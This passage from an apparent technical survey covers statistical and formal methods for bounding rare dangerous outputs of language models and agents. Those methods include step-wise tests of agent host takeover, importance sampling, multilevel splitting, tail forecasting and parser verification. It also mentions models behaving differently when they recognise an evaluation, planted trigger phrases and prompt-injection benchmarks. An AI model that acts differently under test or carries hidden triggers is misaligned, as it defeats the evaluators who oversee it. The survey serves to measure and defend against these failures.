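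Kaur also requires that passing the test reflect a general property of the model, not familiarity with the test. A model that behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation violates this requirement, even if the test prompts are perfectly representative.

When trials depend on one another, the effective sample can be smaller than the number of trials. Suppose the engineer's 10,000 calls are 100 different prompts, each repeated 100 times. The calls test those 100 prompts well, but they include only 100 draws from the prompts users might send. If 3% of all prompts triggered an event every time, the test would have about a 5% chance of missing them all. The bound on the share of such prompts is therefore 3 in 100, not 3 in 10,000. Using 10,000 different prompts, with one call each, would have given a much tighter bound on the average rate. The drawback of fewer calls per prompt is that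 rare outputs are harder to detect for any given prompt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that with about ten outputs per prompt, a tester is very unlikely to see an unsafe output with a one-in-a-million probability.

If two safeguards tend to fail on the same attacks, multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates the chance that both fail. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

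A feasible test may not reveal such a link. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure, and the tester might wrongly take this as support for independence.

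The record also applies only to the version of the product that was tested. After a repair, Littlewood recommends treating the program as new and counting only the clean runs since the last change, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. The same applies to a new model, a different sampling temperature or an extra tool in the harness. A product that changes every week would need a new set of clean runs each week to support a purely statistical claim. An engineer can sometimes avoid this by reading the code and showing that a change cannot affect the relevant path, but the claim is then no longer purely statistical.

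### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have read the parser's code or watched an earlier version run for a year. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results.

This approach suits doubts about whether a flaw exists. In the earlier example, a parser flaw has a 10% chance of existing, and one call in 10,000 would trigger it. 10,000 calls will all be clean about 37% of the time if the flaw exists, and always if it doesn't. So 10,000 clean calls lower the probability of the flaw to about 4%, and 100,000 would lower it to about five in a million. But if only one call in a billion would trigger the flaw, the probability stays at almost exactly 10% after either number of clean calls.

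A full prior requires a probability for every possible rate, which few engineers could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe its basic form. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the required bound b. That prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε and all the rest just above b. After n clean runs, the confidence that the rate is at most b is

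θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose the requirement is a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the goal is one in a million, and the assessor wants to be 95% confident after the test:

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 80% | 15,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. An assessor who starts undecided about the system needs almost as many, while one who starts 90% confident in it needs a quarter as many. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount.

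The main objection is that the saving comes entirely from the prior. If the engineer who claimed 90% should have claimed 50%, the confidence after 7,500 clean runs is 68%, not 95%. Littlewood found little data on how reliable software from a given development process turns out to be, and even good data would describe only the average product. He also cited a study in which physicists were overconfident in their own judgements. On the other hand, the safety records of recent civil aircraft had confirmed the claims engineers made before the aircraft entered service.

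For language models, the obvious source of a prior is an earlier version's record. Salako and Zhao mention methods that start from the belief that a system is no worse than its predecessor. But a new model or harness may be worse, because it may follow hidden instructions more readily or have tools the old one lacked.

Salako and Zhao also show that a longer clean record can reduce confidence when calls may be dependent. For example, an engineer might be 90% sure that calls fail independently at a rate of one in a million. The other 10% goes to a clustered fault, with a 1% chance that conditions throughout the test make every call fail and a 99% chance that no call fails. A clean record of any length therefore has a 99% chance under the clustered fault, but a million clean calls have only a 37% chance under independence. After a million clean calls, the engineer's confidence in independence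 falls from 90% to 77%, and after three million it is 31%. A single failure among many successes would have ruled out this form of clustering, so it could have left the engineer more confident in independence than a perfect record would have. An engineer who suspects clustered faults would do better to vary the conditions between tests than to repeat the same test for longer.

### Testing a task one step at a time

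Some dangerous outcomes require several steps. To take over a host, an agent might have to find a password, connect to another service, install a program and gain wider permissions. Complete successes may be too rare to observe, so testers sometimes test each step separately. They set up the state the agent would be in when the step begins, run the agent from there a few times and count how often it completes the step.

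*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what follows if the agent never passes any step. It uses a record that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each tried four steps of a task ten times without help and failed every time. The result depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

To see why, suppose that the agent has the same chance p of passing each step. The record contains 40 failures in a row, and the calculation uses 97.5% confidence, so

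(1 − p)^40 = 0.025

This gives p = 8.8%. The chance of passing four steps in a row is p^4, or about 6 in 100,000.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to finish. In B attempts (each a single try at one step), such a run can end in B − 3 places. The chance of finishing is therefore at most (B − 3) × p^4, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts. The chance of that is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same test record is enough to show a risk below 1% for only ten attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that both limits also hold when the steps differ in difficulty.

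More testing helps much more if failures erase progress:

| Failed tests at each of four steps | Attempts certified if progress resets | Attempts certified if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests roughly doubles the certified number of attempts when the agent keeps its progress. When progress resets, doubling the tests multiplies the certified number by about 15 at the larger test sizes, because the bound on p falls by nearly half and the risk depends on the fourth power of p.

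Testing whole tasks would take about 61,000 clean runs to reach the same bound of 6 in 100,000 at this confidence, compared with 40 short tests. The smaller number depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that whatever has happened so far in deployment, the agent's chance of passing the next step is never higher than its chance from the prepared test state. The step tests do not check this. Another assumption is that the agent cannot skip a step or reach the goal by another route.

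A hidden common cause would make the assumption false. Suppose that 1% of an operator's machines have a misconfiguration that makes every step easy, and that every step is impossible on the rest. If each step test runs on a randomly chosen machine, the agent will pass each step about 1% of the time. Multiplying the rates for two steps gives one in 10,000, but the true chance of completing both on one machine is 1%, because a machine that allows one step allows the other. Without an assumption about how the steps are related, the 40 failures give only an upper bound of about 9% on the chance of a single complete success.

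The assumption also fails if the agent reaches a step better prepared than the testers expected, or improves with practice. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates built from separate steps can understate the success rate on the whole task.

For an agent in a sandbox, the choice between the two limits depends partly on what the operator does after a failed attempt. Deleting the sandbox each time removes the files and stolen passwords inside it, which brings the system closer to a full reset. Deletion does not erase what an attacker outside has learned or a file that the agent has saved in the user's project folder. An operator who cannot rule out both should use the limit of ten attempts, and even that limit is valid only if the attacker's knowledge does not raise the chance of passing a step above its tested value.

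## Estimating probabilities too small to sample

By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. Some methods can estimate such small probabilities from far fewer runs of a model. Some of these make the rare event happen more often and then correct the estimate to account for that, while others extrapolate from events common enough to observe. All of them replace some of the testing with assumptions, so their estimates can be wrong if the assumptions are wrong.

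### The problem and a test bed

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task low probability estimation. It has three ingredients: an input distribution D, a model M, and a check C that returns 1 if an output has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't. The goal is to estimate

Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

If C recognised outputs that would run forbidden code, this probability would be the rate of dangerous outputs per call. Random sampling gives a usable estimate when the number of samples is well above one divided by the probability. With fewer samples, the estimate is nearly always zero, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

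Wu and Hilton studied a simple version of the problem in which they could find the true probabilities. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and set the temperature to 0 so that only the input was random. They estimated the probability that the model's next token would be a particular target token. They defined eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order, and drew each token of an input independently.

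For each model and input distribution, "Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could then call the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to find most of the targets even once.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, Q, in which the event is more common, and gives each input a weight to correct for this. If D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of input x under the two distributions, the estimate from n samples is

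(1/n) × Σ [D(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × C(M(xᵢ))

Suppose one input in a million contains a certain phrase, and a model writes a dangerous command whenever the phrase appears. A tester who knows the phrase can sample from a distribution in which half the inputs contain it, then correct for the change by giving each dangerous output a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5, or two in a million. A thousand samples produce about 500 dangerous outputs, so the estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million. Sampling from the original distribution would take a million inputs, on average, to produce one dangerous output.

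The estimate is correct on average for any Q that gives every triggering input some probability, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a second phrase, equally common in real traffic, also triggers the command, and Q includes it only once in a billion inputs. The true probability is then two in a million, but a test of 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss the second phrase. The estimate will then be one in a million, and the tester will not be able to tell from the results that it is too low.

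Wu and Hilton built Q automatically in two ways. One method calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's score, makes the tokens that raise it more common, and repeats the calculation on the new inputs. It treats positions separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens are the same. The other takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score, so it can find such combinations. The first method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

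Both methods have to find inputs that cause the event, as red-teaming does. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero. The search would almost certainly miss a planted trigger phrase of eight random tokens, and the estimate would then be zero no matter how often the attacker planned to use the phrase.

### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

Importance sampling can also estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to a single prompt, where the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that such answers are common enough to matter. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Phi-4 complied with 1.0% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token, but with 27.1% at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Llama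 3.1 8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

One method estimates these probabilities with less sampling by creating an unsafe version of each model, which complies more often. It does this by adding a vector to the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass forward. The method samples answers from the unsafe version and weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Rewording a request with no intent to attack could change its probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar ones.

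Long outputs make the weights unstable, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios at every token. If the unsafe model makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% less likely than the original model does, the answer's weight is about 38,000, and one such answer can dominate the estimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate such probabilities by training a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while penalising it for moving too far from the original. The training signal rises smoothly as the output gets closer to the event, so the method needs no examples of the event. They tested it on more than 300 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma 2 2.6B (about 2.6 billion). For the events that were easiest to verify, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800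 times as efficient as random sampling, including the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not one in a million from one in 200,000. The method also depends on the training finding all the important ways the event can happen. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes searching by making successive changes to complete outputs. When Yang and colleagues tested that approach on events rarer than about 10⁻⁵, it found none. They were motivated by agents that run code and delete data, but did not test any agents.

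### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton wanted a method that could work even when nobody can find a triggering input. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

Their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the activations just before the model's last step, which converts them into a score, or logit, for every token:

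1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations for each.
2. Rescale the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and equally spread out.
3. Find the shortest set of rescaled activations that would make the model choose the target token, and use its direction to split every recorded activation into a part along that direction, a, and a remainder, b.
4. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial activations.
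5. Calculate the fraction of these that would make the model choose the target.

Step 4 turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting method avoids checking them one by one. The artificial activations can produce the event even if none of the real ones did.

This works if a and b are independent. Suppose the target appears only when both are unusually large, and each is that large in one input in 1,000. If they are independent, the probability is one in a million, and a few thousand inputs are enough to estimate it. But if the same inputs make both large, the true probability is one in 1,000, and if no input makes both large, it is zero. Step 2 makes a and b uncorrelated, which is a weaker property than independence, and their correlation on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how they behave on extreme ones.

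In Wu and Hilton's tests, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than random sampling but worse than both forms of importance sampling. The comparison favoured importance sampling in one respect, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. The adjustment replaced estimates of zero with positive numbers, and it used a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone estimating the risk of a real product wouldn't know.

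### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps. It needs a score s that shows how close a case is to the event, and a series of levels L₁, L₂, … L_K, with the event at the last one. The probability of the event is then

Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K₋₁)

To estimate the probability of a rare event, a tester draws 1,000 cases and sets the first level at the score that the best 100 reach. The tester then discards the other 900, copies the best 100 until there are 1,000 cases again, and changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a case below the level. The best 100 of these set the second level. If each level keeps a tenth of the cases, an event with a probability of one in a million lies at the sixth level, because 0.1⁶ is one in a million. Reaching that level takes six groups of 1,000 cases,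 plus the computing needed to change the copies.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this to activations instead of text. Changing a single word can completely alter a text's meaning, but activations are continuous, so the method can change them in small steps. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the event happens when the score reaches zero. The method keeps about 40% of its 2,000 cases at each level, so an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

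The random changes need to produce activations that real inputs could plausibly cause, so Parulekar and Liu draw 65,536 real inputs, rescale their activations, and assume that each component follows a Student-t distribution. This bell-shaped curve gives extreme values more probability than the normal curve does. The method estimates the event's probability under this assumed distribution, and some of the extreme activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text.

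The choice of curve can greatly affect the estimate. On 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, Parulekar and Liu found that 8% of estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with their usual curve, compared with 92% with a normal curve and none with a curve that gave extreme values even more probability than the usual one. Ordinary samples alone would give a tester little evidence for choosing between these curves, because the curves differ most at extreme values that such samples rarely reach.

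Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's models and targets, but did not adjust the estimates with the true probabilities. Without this adjustment, importance sampling performed worst, because it often returned zero for the rarest targets. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more between targets. One standard deviation of its error was a factor of five in some settings and more than 1,000 in the worst. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per target as Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

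Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal these errors, because five runs may agree and all be wrong by the same factor of 1,000. When Parulekar and Liu ran each method five times on the same targets, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors.

Even the true probabilities were uncertain for the rarest targets. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four events, which gives a standard error of about 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest events, splitting no longer beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on every model, but it still had an advantage when they gave more weight to the rarest remaining targets.

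*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a model's output. The method periodically shifts more of the sampling budget to the partial outputs that seem most likely to lead to the event, based on the model's internal representations. It samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need an unsafe copy, and it was more efficient than random sampling on both small and large models.

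Splitting is harder to apply to an event that either happens or doesn't, such as an agent deleting important data, because the tester has to devise a score for how close a partial output is to the event. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score is the probability that the partial output will end in the event, but for an empty output that probability is the number the tester is trying to estimate.

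### The cost of an estimate that is too low

The owner may pay for a stronger sandbox than the product needs if an estimate is ten times too high, or release the product with too weak a sandbox if it is ten times too low. The better estimation method therefore depends on how much worse the owner considers an underestimate than an overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu make this choice explicit with a scoring rule. For a true probability p and an estimate e, the penalty is

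p^(α−2) × ∫ from p to e of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The number ε is tiny and keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes a tenfold error count about the same whether the true probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The owner chooses α, which sets how much more a low estimate costs than a high one. Leaving out ε, the penalties for a tenfold error are:

| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
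|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 40.5 |

Wu and Hilton's scoring rule, the Itakura–Saito loss, is the case where α is 2 and ε is zero. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for comparing methods neutrally and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks.

The choice of α can reverse the ranking of methods. On the one-layer model, splitting had an average penalty of 17 at α = 1.5, compared with 67 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition. At α = 2, splitting's penalty on the same estimates rose to 670 because a few of them were far too low, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition's fell to 8. An owner who mainly fears missing a risk would choose Quadratic Logit Decomposition, despite its larger bias. But a method that usually overestimates doesn't provide an upper bound, since its estimate can still be too low for the event that matters.

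### Forecasting from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small sample of queries to forecast how bad the worst query in a large deployment will be, whereas the methods so far estimate the probability of an event directly. The forecast starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be measurable even if no dangerous answer appears in testing, because the probability of a specific answer can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities.

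Their method has four steps:

1. Find the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller fraction that represents the worst query in the deployment.

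The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. Even if a test of 1,000 queries produced no dangerous answers, the forecast for 100,000 queries would therefore include one that produces a dangerous answer one time in ten.

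Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models, 3.5 Sonnet and 3 Haiku, and their base models. The queries asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and in most tests the behaviour was the model outputting one specific harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce the behaviour. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

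The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts, 72% of which were within a factor of ten, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, instead of only the worst ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

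They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when up to 500,000 queries are each answered once. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. In smaller tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they counted any answer that contained a key piece of information, and forecast the risk from the worst query to within a factor of about 1.5 on average. This version needed at least 100 sampled answers for each query.

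The forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution, so they don't cover attackers who change their queries in response to the model. They also assume that the worst queries are more extreme versions of the ones in the test. If someone has planted a trigger phrase in the model, the ten highest scores will probably come from queries without the phrase, so the line fitted to those scores will contain no information about the phrase's effect.

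### Sound lower bounds

Nazeri and colleagues avoid sampling error by adding up the exact probabilities of harmful outputs. For a fixed prompt, the possible outputs form a tree, in which each branch is a token with a known probability. A program searches part of the tree:

1. It starts with an empty output, which has probability 1.
2. It picks the most promising partial output, using a score that combines the output's probability with how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful answers.
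3. It adds each permitted next token in turn and calculates the probability of each longer output.
4. If an oracle (a program or a person) labels one of these outputs harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used half its budget, then spends the rest extending promising outputs with their most probable tokens.

If the search finds two separate harmful outputs, one with probability three in ten million and the other with probability one in ten million, the probability of harm is at least four in ten million. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so the bound is valid even if the score in step 2 is misleading. However, a poor score may make the search miss most of the harmful outputs.

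In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for Python packages for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the oracle checked for three package names. At temperature 1.0, with only the 20 most probable tokens allowed at each step, the lower bound was 4.3 in 100 million. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound from ordinary sampling was 9.2%, which is high because each method was limited to 1,000 tokens, enough for fewer than 40 complete answers. With 10,000 answers and no matches, it would have been about 0.04%, still more than 8,000 times the lower bound. For another prompt on Phi-4, the lower bounds at the same temperature were only two or three in 100 trillion.

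A lower bound can prove that a risk exists. If users sent the Wi-Fi prompt 100 million times under the tested settings, they would get at least four of the unwanted answers on average. But the bound doesn't rule out a true probability of 5%. For Phi-4 at temperature 0.2, the search found nothing and the bound was zero. A lower bound of zero holds for any probability, so it gives no reassurance.

Showing that the probability is small would require checking nearly all of the tree. If a search followed enough tokens to cover 90% of the probability at every step, the complete outputs it reached after 128 tokens would have a total probability of 0.9¹²⁸, or about one in 700,000. The search could not rule out that all the other outputs are harmful.

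The lower bound is also sound only for the event that the oracle defines. If the oracle checks for package names, it will count an answer that names a package to warn against it, so the total may be a valid lower bound on mentions of the package but not on harmful advice.

### How far these results are from code execution

The published tests leave out most of what makes arbitrary code execution hard to estimate:

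| Source | What varies | Event | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | The input | One particular next token | One to four layers |
| Angell and colleagues | The output, for a fixed prompt | An answer that a judge model rates as harmful | Five models, including Phi-4 |
| Yang and colleagues | The output, for a fixed prompt | A property that a program can check | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2.6B |
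| Jones and colleagues | The query, and in some tests the output | Mostly one specific sentence or keyword | Claude 3 and 3.5 models |
| Nazeri and colleagues | The output, for a fixed prompt | Mostly a forbidden word or phrase | Phi-4, Llama 3.2 3B |

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single dangerous token would be easy to filter out. But an attack on the vLLM parser needed a complete tool call with a Python expression in the right argument, and an attacker could write that expression in many ways. The estimated probability of one version would be only a lower bound on the total probability. Parulekar and Liu say their method is untested at the scale of modern models.

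Importance sampling over inputs also requires the exact probability of each input under D, because that probability is part of the weight. Researchers can calculate it when they define the distribution themselves, but nobody can calculate the probability that an assistant will fetch a given web page. Wu and Hilton suggest using the output of another generative model as D. Researchers could then calculate the weights, but the estimate would apply to the pages that model generates, and an attacker could write a page that it would be very unlikely to generate.

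Most of the methods need the model's token probabilities, and several need its activations or weights. A company that rents a model over the internet may get none of these, so the supplier may be the only one able to make the estimate. But the supplier may not know which tools and parsers the company has connected to the model.

Even a small error rate in the check C can also distort the estimate when the event is rare. Suppose one output in ten million is dangerous, and the check wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. Ten million outputs will produce one correct alarm and about 1,000 false ones, so the estimate will be about 1,000 times too high. For code execution, an engineer can run each output in a disposable sandbox and look for a forbidden effect, which is probably more reliable than asking a model to judge the text. But this detects only the effects someone thought to look for,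 and for a coding agent, it can't show whether the user had asked for the command.

The calculator that runs model-written Python comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its outputs are short, its owner can choose a model with open weights, and a simple program can check whether an output contains anything except numbers and arithmetic operators. An engineer could use importance sampling to estimate how often a given prompt leads to a forbidden program. But running the same check before executing each output would block those programs, however improbable they are.

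## What formal verification can and cannot prove

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The proof covers every input to the model, including inputs nobody has tested, and a computer can often check it. For example, a short argument shows that a check that accepts only numbers and arithmetic operators works on every input, and formal verification turns such arguments into proofs.

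For the calculator, the specification might be that evaluating an accepted expression never calls a function. Evaluating a single number calls no function. If two expressions can be evaluated without a function call, so can the expression that joins them with a plus sign or one of the other operators. Every accepted expression consists of numbers joined this way, so the specification holds for expressions of any length.

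The proof does not depend on an input distribution, and an attacker cannot find an exception to it within the formal model of the calculator. The real calculator may still differ from that model. In Python, for example, a plus sign can call a function if an operand's type defines its own addition, so the proof relies on the operands being plain numbers.

An engineer could try to prove properties of the language model, the code it writes, or the software around both, but the chances of success differ greatly among the three.

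### The language model

A model with fixed weights, a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length has finitely many possible prompts and outputs. A program could in principle list them all and calculate the probability of each, so any question about them is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finds the answer. But the list is far too long for this to be practical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 different outputs of 100 tokens.

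The most natural specification, that the model never writes a dangerous tool call, is false under ordinary sampling because every possible output has some probability, except where rounding makes it zero. A proof could at best show that the probability of a dangerous call is below some limit, or that the call never occurs with a setting such as temperature 0 or top-k.

Researchers can prove properties of smaller networks. Many of their tools use bound propagation, which calculates bounds on the values each neuron can take when the inputs vary within given ranges. Suppose an input a lies between 0 and 1, one neuron passes it on unchanged as h, and the next calculates h − a. The result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges uses 0 to 1 for both h and a, so it calculates a range of −1 to 1 for h − a.

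Splitting the input range into separate cases tightens the bound. With two cases, a from 0 to 0.5 and a from 0.5 to 1, the bound shrinks to ±0.5, and with 1,000 cases it shrinks to ±0.001. However, splitting each of ten inputs into 1,000 pieces would give 10^30 cases. Better tools also track how neurons depend on one another, which gives exactly 0 in this example, and split only where the bounds are still too loose. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, combines these techniques.

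*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is that no change smaller than a given size to one image alters the class the network assigns to it. A competing tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample, and a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns. The time limits for a set of related problems may total no more than six hours.

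The field is growing. The 2025 neural network verification competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven teams entered in 2026. The networks include ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions and has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters.

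Large language models are hard to verify partly because they have billions of parameters, and partly because a proof would have to cover so many inputs. A proof about small changes to one image covers a tiny region of the possible inputs. Ruling out dangerous tool calls would require a proof about every prompt, including ones an attacker has yet to write, and changing one word of a prompt can change its whole meaning. No result in the competition comes close to such a proof.

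### The code the model writes

A checker could instead examine each program before it runs, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what such a checker can do. The theorem applies to any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its text is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

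The same reasoning applies to a property such as "deletes a file":

1. Suppose a perfect checker for this property exists.
2. Take any program P, and write a program Q that simulates P without touching any real files, then deletes one real file.
3. Q deletes a file if P eventually finishes, and never does if P runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P finishes.

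Alan Turing's 1936 work on computability implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe to run. Any checker that always gives a verdict must therefore accept some unsafe programs or reject some safe ones.

A security engineer can choose a checker that rejects some safe programs over one that accepts some unsafe ones. The calculator's check rejects every program that calls a function, but it also rejects harmless programs, such as one that sorts a list. Logicians call a checker sound if it never accepts a program that violates the specification. Rice's theorem allows sound checkers, but it rules out a sound checker that also accepts every safe program.

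The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs and about restricted languages. In a language without unbounded loops or recursion, every program finishes, so the argument above does not apply. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no computer has, but even one gigabyte of memory has about 2^(8 billion) possible states, far too many for a checker to explore.

Another option is to require the model to supply a proof along with its code, an arrangement George Necula proposed in 1997 under the name proof-carrying code. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. The owner therefore has to trust only the checker, even if the model was careless or influenced by an attacker.

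Type systems, which let a compiler reject programs that misuse certain values, are a lighter version of the same idea. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares two systems that require an agent's code to pass such a check, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and messaging with prompt injections planted in the data. One system, TypeGuard, resisted all 105 attacks in the messaging tasks. It completed 15 of the 21 tasks without its security policies and eight with them, so its safety came partly from rejecting a lot of code.

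### The software around the model

Proofs about the surrounding software can treat the model's output as arbitrary text. If a parser is safe for every possible string, it is safe for whatever the model writes, under any prompt and at any temperature. Such a proof doesn't require analysing the model, whose opacity and randomness make its behaviour hard to verify.

To prove that a parser has no path to a sink, an engineer lists every function the parser can call, directly or indirectly, and confirms that none of them runs text as code. If a line might call any of several functions, the list has to include them all. The repaired vLLM parser is a plausible candidate for such a proof because it replaces eval with a function that accepts only plain values.

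A proof covers only the properties in its specification. Python's documentation warns that this safer function, literal_eval, can crash the interpreter on some inputs, so the parser could satisfy "never runs text as code" but violate "never crashes". The argument also covers only the Python source. Much of Python itself is written in C, where a memory error can let an attacker run code without any call to eval.

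The inference engine can also restrict the output as the model generates it. In constrained decoding, before drawing each token, the engine excludes those that would break a chosen grammar. If the grammar permits only arithmetic, any other output has probability zero, even if the model would be likely to produce it without the constraint. The guarantee comes from the engine's code, so an engineer can try to verify it without analysing the network.

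### Separating instructions from data

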